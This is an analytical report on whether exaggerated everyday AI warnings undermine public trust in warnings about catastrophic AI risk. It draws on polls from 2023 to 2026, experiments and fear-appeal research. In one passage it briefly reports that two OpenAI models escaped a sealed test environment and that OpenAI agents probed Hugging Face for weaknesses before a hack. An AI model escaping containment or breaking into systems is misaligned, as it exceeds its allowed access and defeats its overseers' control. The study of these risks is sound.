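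Meanwhile, some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes death. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. The government abandoned the programme.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, described a "progressive loss of credibility" for public health authorities. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, repeats that judgement. The trouble extended beyond swine flu. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in early 1977, wrote in his introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair* that he almost immediately had to decide whether to release stocks of influenza vaccine that officials had been holding back.

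The original warning was probably an honest mistake. Kilbourne later defended his advice as based on the science available in an unprecedented situation. But some of his reasoning was weak. Sencer and Millar (2006) note in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that he had said pandemics came every 11 years. By 2005, the world had gone 37 years without one.

The authorities overestimated the danger of flu and gave millions of healthy people a vaccine whose side effects they had not foreseen. If they had only asked people to wash their hands for a winter, most Americans would probably have forgotten the episode. For those who became paralysed, the missed danger in the vaccine mattered much more than the false alarm about flu. Ford was also running for election that year, so sceptics could question his motives as well as his advisers' competence.

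The FTC's advice to hang up and call a grandson back is about as harmless as washing hands, so people should easily forgive a false alarm. Some precautions against catastrophic AI would require far greater sacrifices. If governments halted AI development for five years and later learned that the systems had been safe, patients who had missed out on new treatments would have good reason to be angry.

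### Are warnings of extinction advertisements?

People can question AI companies' motives for issuing warnings. Lewis argued in his CSIS essay that companies had learned to use people's taste for apocalyptic stories to get attention. The charge became more pointed in October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and while both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering selling shares to the public.

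In a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Boston College communication professor Serazio (2026) argues that companies worth so much money need to appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history. A warning that AI could end civilisation also suggests that it can handle simple tasks such as answering emails. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, whether or not anybody intends it to.

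Jones (2026) is angrier. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, he calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful. He complains that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity, and that journalists simply repeated the claim of a 10% chance of extinction. He also suspects that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms such as bias and copyright theft. Although he no longer trusts the people giving the warnings, he still considers rogue AI a serious threat and thinks the exaggeration makes it harder to take seriously.

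Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that fear sells AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The ones he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If talk of extinction attracted customers, one might expect commercials to use it. Such talk may work better on investors, who want to know whether a company's technology could change the world.

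Petty, Fleming and colleagues describe consistent findings that people trust a source more when it seems to argue against its own interest. AI companies can seem to do this when they tell politicians that their product might kill everyone, because that invites politicians to restrict it. This is a common argument that the warnings aren't advertising. But people disagree about what the companies' interest is. Jones suspects that AI companies want regulation because the cost of complying would hurt smaller rivals.

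The kind of regulation a company supports is a better guide to its motives than whether it supports regulation at all. A $10 million licence would burden a start-up far more than a company with billions in revenue, so the larger company's support for one proves little about its motives. A company that gave an outside body the power to stop it from training a dangerous system would be risking its own business. It would also be offering the public something close to the local board in Slovic's experiment, which could close the plant.

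Warnings from independent scientists are a stronger reply to the charge that the danger is just marketing. Researchers as well as executives signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Outside scientists can still be biased or wrong, but a plan to sell shares can't explain why a university researcher with no stake in an AI company fears losing control of AI.

Coxon is somewhere in between. He gave up his job, so he is less likely to have been trying to sell Anthropic's products, although he might still benefit if he kept shares in the company. His resignation is some evidence that he is sincere, but not that 10% is a good estimate, and Jones is right to ask for the reasoning behind it.

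A warning issued purely as marketing can still be true. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence either way and should leave a listener's beliefs about the danger unchanged. Critics are therefore wrong to treat a profit motive as proof that the danger is invented.

### One voice or several?

A police force, a charity, an AI company and a scientific panel may all warn about AI in the same week. If the public doesn't distinguish between them, any one of them can damage the credibility of the others.

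People seem to tell such sources apart. Eiser and White surveyed British people by post about the risks of mobile phones and of building on former industrial land. Respondents trusted scientists and doctors much more than businesses or the national government. They also trusted friends and family, even though in the mobile phone survey people thought they knew more about the risks than their friends did. In Twyman's study, students learned which of two advisers was more accurate after only 16 rounds. They showed no significant preference for the government agency or the consumer organisation apart from its accuracy.

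However, distrust can spread among people who do the same job. In another of Eiser and White's experiments, people read about a doctor who had wrongly judged a situation to be safe. They lost a good deal of trust in that doctor and a smaller amount in doctors generally. By the same logic, if OpenAI exaggerated a danger, Anthropic would probably lose more trust than the police would. A charity that exaggerated should reduce trust in other charities more than trust in a panel of scientists.

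The British surveys are about 20 years old and didn't cover AI companies. More recent polls mostly measure whether people like AI or want it regulated. Serazio, citing a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, calls AI "deeply unpopular", and Jones cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, for the finding that 89% of the public support regulating it. These results don't show whom people believe, because someone can dislike AI, want it regulated and still think its makers are exaggerating.

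People may also judge a warning by a group broader than a profession. Jones puts Coxon, who had just left his company in protest, among the "Tech Bros" along with Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He counts Gates's promise to end spam and Musk's promise to put a man on Mars against the group's credibility. Those were optimistic predictions from other people about other technologies, so they are poor evidence about Coxon. But a reader who thinks like Jones will see Coxon as part of a Silicon Valley group that has been wrong for 20 years.

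Scientists sometimes issue warnings together with company executives, as they did in 2023. The executives' names help attract attention and show that people inside the industry share the concern. But a reader who distrusts the executives may then dismiss the scientists too, even though the scientists have nothing to sell.

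## Have warnings about AI lost credibility so far?

The frontier-risk warnings of September 2026 reached a huge audience, and most Americans told pollsters that they took the danger seriously. Years of everyday AI warnings clearly haven't made the public stop listening. But people might have been even more concerned if the everyday warnings had been more accurate, and a poll can't test that.

### The warnings of September 2026

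When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post got more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei then wrote an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

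Others had given similar warnings before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. If each warning had made people pay less attention to the next, Coxon's should have had the smallest audience.

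Views don't measure belief, though, since someone who shares a post to mock it also adds to the count. Lichtenberg suggests that the post may have set off an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Many Americans had also turned against AI for other reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Someone angry about their electricity bill may readily agree that AI is dangerous without having thought much about Coxon's argument.

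### What people told pollsters

A few days after Coxon's post, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

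Other polls found similar levels of worry. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

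The wording of the questions may explain much of the apparent new alarm in these figures, because it is much easier to agree that something could happen than to worry that it will. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is no higher. But when YouGov asked Americans in the same year how concerned they were that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, only 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

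The Politico result is also hard to compare with earlier polls. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in early summer in which 27% said human extinction from AI was likely. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might well call the risk moderate or significant but wouldn't call extinction likely, so the difference between this 27% and Politico's 63% doesn't show that belief more than doubled over the summer.

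Comparing polls carelessly can also make concern appear to have fallen. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans told YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast, compared with the 64% in October. But a different organisation ran the October poll, and a seven-point gap between two pollsters is not unusual.

Support for a pause also depends on which answers a poll offers. Politico found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Apparently, many people who would choose a pause over continuing would settle for a slowdown.

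Polls by campaigners need especially careful reading. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes the statement easier to agree with, because a person can accept it and still expect companies to build the safeguards.

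### One question over several years

It is safer to look for a loss of credibility by comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster over time. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans its question about the end of the human race, and YouGov (2023) repeated it that November. MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reported the next two results.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
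|---|---|
| 2023, first poll | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Of the poll results, the ten-point fall by late 2024 comes closest to supporting the main claim. YouGov surveyed people roughly three weeks after that year's American election, when predictions that deepfakes would upend it had just failed.

But those failed predictions probably didn't cause the fall, because if they had, people should have stopped worrying about deepfakes first. In March 2025, 58% of Americans were still very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, and 63% were in June. A better explanation may be that chatbots were startling in early 2023 and much more familiar by the end of 2024.

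Concern about extinction rose by six points between March and June 2025, while concern about deepfakes rose by five. This fits the opposite hypothesis, that fear of everyday dangers makes people more likely to fear catastrophe, though more news about AI could have raised both. The changes are also small. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, and if the March poll's was similar, chance alone could produce a difference of almost six.

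By September 2026 the trend had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in the third week of September.

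If warnings about catastrophic AI risk have lost credibility with any group, it is probably conservatives, whose concern stayed flat while AI became far more powerful. But scam alerts and deepfake stories reach people of all political views, so they would probably have made liberals weary of warnings too. President Trump has dismissed the warnings of extinction, and many of his supporters probably take their view from him. Even so, 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 told Politico's pollsters that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

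### Concerned, but distrustful

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) must therefore belong to both groups. Distrusting the people who run AI companies doesn't stop someone from believing that AI is dangerous.

This may be because people can distrust a company's judgement while believing its warnings. The Quinnipiac question was about trust in general. Someone who thinks AI executives are reckless has more reason to fear what they are building. Semafor reports that only 27% of Americans in the Bentley–Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. If people distrust AI companies because they think the companies are reckless, less trust could mean more concern, the reverse of what the cry-wolf argument predicts.

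The same may not be true of other sources. The FTC warns people about AI but doesn't build it, so someone who loses trust in the FTC has no reason to become more afraid of AI. These polls covered companies, businesses and politicians, but didn't measure trust in the agencies and charities that give everyday warnings.

People who say they fear for human survival may not have loss of control in mind, either. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73% may be imagining a terrorist using a chatbot. For them, a warning of catastrophe is much like an everyday warning about criminals using AI, so if they believe one, they should easily believe the other.

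### Did real incidents keep belief high?

In 2026 people also had real events to judge by, such as the hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. That month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in which they asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed test environment. On the day it reported the Politico poll, The Express Tribune ran a story about OpenAI agents looking for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

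People who had read about these break-outs had good reason to take Coxon and Amodei more seriously, so the incidents could have made up for any loss of trust from exaggerated warnings.

The polls show little sign of such an effect. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026 the figure was 55%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). At the end of September 2026 it was 53%. Opinion had worsened before the July disclosures and didn't get noticeably worse afterwards.

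However, that question is a poor test, because an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has almost no effect on most people's daily lives. A better test would be to ask people an identically worded question about human survival before and after an incident, and to ask whether they had heard about the incident. Without such data, no one can tell how much of the concern in September came from the break-outs, Coxon's post or a general dislike of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said AI made them angry had already risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, before Coxon resigned.

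### Concern is not action

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among the 27% who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters surveyed) left it out of their top two.

Some people who told pollsters that the world is ending probably didn't mean it very seriously, since their answer had no consequences for them. Others may have thought there was nothing they could do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the story to their own lives. All three problems would exist even if every scam alert had been accurate, so public inaction is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

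Politicians, at least, responded more strongly in September. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll from shortly before the November midterms in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People who support a policy may not choose a candidate because of it. But politicians would have struggled to justify ignoring these warnings by claiming that the public didn't believe them.

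### An experiment in the other direction

Experiments can supply the comparison group that polls lack. The largest relevant experiment tested whether talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and discrimination. This worry is almost the reverse of the cry-wolf claim. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argue that such a diversion occurs, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

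*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in its title in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in content but not in tone.

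Afterwards, people rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several ideas, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

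The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Figures in bold remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
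| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously and didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main exception was a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of those harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. Based on the published figures for that experiment, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered any rating of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

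In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. Some people may have doubted the existential scenarios too much to imagine them properly.

The results don't show how long the changes lasted or what happens when people read such headlines every week for years. Talk of catastrophe could also distract institutions rather than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether such talk affects research funding or what regulators pay attention to.

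The experiments also tested the reverse of the cry-wolf claim: whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about everyday harms. They therefore don't show that everyday warnings leave frontier-risk warnings unharmed. Someone can still worry about scams after reading about extinction, yet be so tired of scam stories that they skip the next article about extinction.

One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Their published estimates concern the effects of the existential headlines, but the data are public, so another researcher could compare this group's fear of catastrophe with the control group's. The comparison would show whether ordinary stories about everyday harms raise or lower that fear. It wouldn't show the effect of exaggeration, because the headlines weren't designed to be exaggerated and nobody told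 the readers that they were.

### A talk at Harvard

A smaller study tested whether a frontier-risk warning could still persuade people in 2026. In March, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event.

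Both surveys asked how likely AI would be to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

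People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The well informed had probably heard most of Soares's arguments before and already taken them into account. Habituation from hearing the warning often is a less likely explanation, because they had started with estimates much like everyone else's, so they hadn't stopped believing the warning.

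The audience had chosen to hear a speaker argue that AI might kill everyone, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. About half of the 180 people who attended didn't complete both surveys, and some of those who did may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was also no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted.

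People who were tired of AI warnings would not have attended, so the survey is reasonable evidence that a warning can still persuade interested newcomers. It can't show whether other people have stopped paying attention.

### The missing experiment

The obvious way to test the main claim is to show people an exaggerated warning about everyday AI, let them discover the exaggeration, and then show them a warning about catastrophic AI risk. No known experiment has done this, though one may exist.

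Researchers could run it with six groups, chosen at random.

| Group | What people read first | What they read a few days later |
|---|---|---|
| A | An accurate alert about cloned voices | An unrelated article |
| B | An exaggerated alert about cloned voices | An unrelated article |
| C | The same exaggerated alert | An article showing that the alert was exaggerated |
| D | An unrelated article | The facts from group C's article, without any mention of the alert |
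| E | An exaggerated flood warning | An article showing that the warning was exaggerated |
| F | An unrelated article | Another unrelated article |

A week later, everyone would read the same warning about losing control of advanced AI. Half of each group would read that it came from the organisation behind the alerts, and half that it came from an independent panel of scientists. The researchers would ask how likely people thought a loss of control was and how honest and competent they considered the source. They should also measure people's willingness to make a small sacrifice, such as giving up part of their payment to support AI safety research, because it is easy to express concern in a survey.

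The comparison between groups C and D matters most. Both groups would read that voice-cloning scams are rarer than people think, which might by itself make them less worried about catastrophe, but only group C would learn that somebody had misled them. If group C then believed the frontier-risk warning less than group D did, the exaggeration would explain the difference.

Group E would show whether a flood warning exposed as exaggerated does as much damage as an AI alert exposed the same way. If it does, people would be losing faith in warnings generally. Groups A and B would test the more common situation, in which nobody corrects the exaggeration. If both groups ended up more concerned about catastrophe than group F, everyday warnings would be helping frontier-risk warnings, at least until someone exposed the exaggeration.

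One alert would probably have a small effect, so the experiment would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 9,400 in total, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparing the two sources within each group would require more people.

The researchers could use a real exaggerated warning, McAfee's announcement that AI voice scams had affected one in four adults, and follow it with the FBI's figures on how little money people reported losing to family-distress scams. They would have to tell everyone the truth at the end, including the people in group B.

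If the experiment found no effect, the question would still be open, because seeing one alert exposed as exaggerated is very different from seeing this happen repeatedly over ten years. A longer study could send people alerts every month and follow them for a year or more. A bank that already sends customers dramatic emails about cloned voices could start such a study by sending a more accurate version to a random half of those customers.

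## How strongly, and with how much certainty, should officials warn?

Nobody has measured how exaggerated scam alerts affect belief in warnings about frontier AI risk, but officials still have to decide how to word their alerts. A campaigner might advise making them as frightening as possible so that people read them and hang up on scammers, and research supports part of this advice.

### The case for frightening people

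A *fear appeal* is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined experiments on 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants in all. The messages covered subjects such as smoking, HIV and safe driving. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, so about 61% of the people who got the more frightening message responded better than the average person in the comparison group. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

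Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they included an *efficacy statement*, which assures people that they can do what the message advises or that doing it will help. The average effect was 0.43 with one and 0.21 without. The average effect was also 0.43 when the message asked people to do something once, and 0.21 when they had to keep doing it. "Hang up and ring him back" is therefore more likely to work than "be careful what you post online".

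Messages that stressed both how bad the harm would be and people's own risk had a clear effect on behaviour, but messages that stressed only how bad it would be did not. This is a problem for frontier-risk warnings, which describe an enormous harm but seldom give private individuals a reason to feel particularly at risk or anything they can do about it.

A fear appeal can be accurate, and moderate fear seems to be enough. In the 21 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare high with moderate fear, the extra fear made no detectable difference (−0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24). The margin is wide, so extra fear could still help or hurt somewhat. But officials with a true and fairly frightening story have no good evidence that exaggerating it would persuade more people.

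Other reviews found less support for fear appeals. *Threatening communication* found only six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In those six, threats changed behaviour only when people also had an effective way to respond. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

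### When people find out

For about four fifths of the samples in the large meta-analysis, researchers measured people's responses on the same day they saw the warning. People may take longer than that to discover an exaggeration, so the meta-analysis can't show whether the benefits of exaggerating last.

Two experiments on Covid-19 vaccines studied how people responded after learning that what they had been told was wrong. In one, reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" bring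 infections down. Everyone then learned that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

At first, the confident announcement produced no more trust or willingness to get vaccinated than the cautious one. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had read the confident version. The true figure was outside the cautious range too, so people seem to have given the government credit for admitting doubt even though its estimate was wrong. The cautious announcement also explained why the estimate was imprecise, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that explanation from the effect of the range.

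Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, found much the same with 2,165 British adults. Giving people a range of plausible values for a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness did not significantly reduce their belief in the figures or their willingness to take the vaccine. When later results were worse but still inside the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who had not.

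In both experiments the government had been too optimistic, and people learned they were less safe than they had thought. Someone who learns that voice-cloning scams are rarer than an alert implied gets good news. She may feel relieved, as many people did after tornado false alarms, and forgive the agency more quickly. The loss of trust from an exaggerated warning could therefore be smaller than these experiments suggest, unless she concludes that the agency misled her on purpose.

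### Probabilities or instructions

An official can give people the probability of a danger or tell them what to do. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared these approaches in a game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Half of the students had to pay 75 tokens for protection, so for them it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%.

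These students were in the position of people warned about a rare danger. Their best strategy was to ignore the risk most of the time and occasionally take an expensive precaution.

| What the students saw each round | Bought protection when it was worthwhile | Declined it when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Advice and probability | 82% | 83% |

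Far fewer students bought the expensive protection when given only advice than when given only the probability. Giving them both produced results close to the better of the two in each column. Similarly, adding the probability to the computer's advice raised compliance in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game.

Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of flat advice mostly to a cry-wolf effect. "Take the cost" sounds certain, so a student who pays and then sees no loss feels misled, while one who read "80%" knew that this would sometimes happen. They estimate that each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds of following a call to leave the usual course by about 9% for students who saw only advice and about 5% for students who saw probabilities. In a second study, they told students how they had worked out the advice, but found little evidence that this explanation could replace the number.

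For the other half of the students, protection cost only 25 tokens and was usually worth buying. In this group, advice alone worked better than the probability alone. Students who saw only the advice bought protection on 87% of the occasions when they should have, compared with 78% for those who saw only the probability. When a precaution is inexpensive and nearly always sensible, people may use the probability as an excuse to skip it.

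Calling a grandson back is an inexpensive, ordinary precaution, so a scam alert should plainly tell people to do it. Halting AI development would be expensive and unusual, so anyone who asks for it should state a probability. Unfortunately, officials who warn about advanced AI don't have exact probabilities, as the students did.

### Admitting doubt

Officials who can't give an exact figure can give a range or say in words that they aren't sure. Many fear that either will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, everyone read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be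 somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations and barely changed trust in the people who produced it. The statement in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The results were similar for immigration figures, a subject on which the British disagree strongly. The researchers also tried a range on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. The readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before.

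Small words such as "estimated" did no harm, mainly because people didn't read them as a sign of doubt. Officials who add "up to" or "an estimated" to a dramatic figure therefore protect themselves from blame if it is wrong, but tell the public little about how uncertain it is.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, confirmed the result with Covid-19 figures and 10,519 people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as the opposite.

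These ranges were mostly narrow and came from sampling error, which any statistician would calculate in much the same way. A range for the chance of catastrophe from AI would be very wide and would reflect disagreement among experts. According to the research that Stedtnitz and colleagues review, people react worse to disagreement among experts than to other kinds of uncertainty. An honest range for catastrophic AI risk would therefore probably reduce trust more than an honest range for unemployment. Hiding the disagreement would be a poor alternative, since the experts disagree in public.

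### What honesty costs

It is easier to admit that a figure is imprecise than to admit something that weakens the case for acting. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the effect of the harder admission on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read about a hypothetical vaccine's drawbacks, such as being less effective than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurances, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

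Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to get vaccinated, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls this "a real dilemma" for politicians, who want as many people as possible to get vaccinated quickly.

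Officials face the same dilemma when they issue warnings. If they admit that a danger is rare, fewer people will probably act now, but if they hide that fact, they risk making people trust every later warning less.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 people in 100 follow an honest alert and 55 follow an exaggerated one. Suppose also that if the public discovers the exaggeration, two fewer people follow each of the agency's later alerts. If discovery is certain, the exaggerated alert does more harm than good once the agency has sent three more. If the chance of discovery is even, it takes six on average, and the FTC and the FBI will send many more than that.

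This calculation is least convincing for a warning of catastrophe. If the next warning about advanced AI were the only one that mattered, trust saved for later would be worthless, and someone who sincerely feared the worst might think exaggeration justified. Even then, it is doubtful that exaggerating would help. A frightened family can leave the coast in an hour, but a law on AI takes months or years to pass, and opponents would probably expose the exaggeration before the warning had achieved anything.

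Openness also doesn't always reduce compliance. In a British trial in April 2021, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues rewrote persuasive messages about Covid-19 vaccines as balanced accounts of benefits and risks (*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, 2022). People trusted the balanced versions no less, and those most important to persuade, who had been neutral or negative about the vaccine, trusted them slightly more, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

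Officials can also exaggerate doubt. After pressure from the Trump administration, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its website in November 2025 to say that science could not rule out a link between vaccines and autism. The previous version had said there was no link, which is the scientific consensus. The University of Vienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* describes an experiment in which 2,989 Americans read the old version, the new one or neither. The new version made people less willing to get vaccinated and lowered their trust in the CDC. Expressing more doubt therefore doesn't automatically earn trust, and officials need to match their doubt to the evidence, as they do their alarm.

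### Two messages from 2026

In September 2026, while Coxon's resignation was still in the news, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, as Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported. The article also mentions a research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July and thought it might already be "too late to avoid" AI eradicating humanity.

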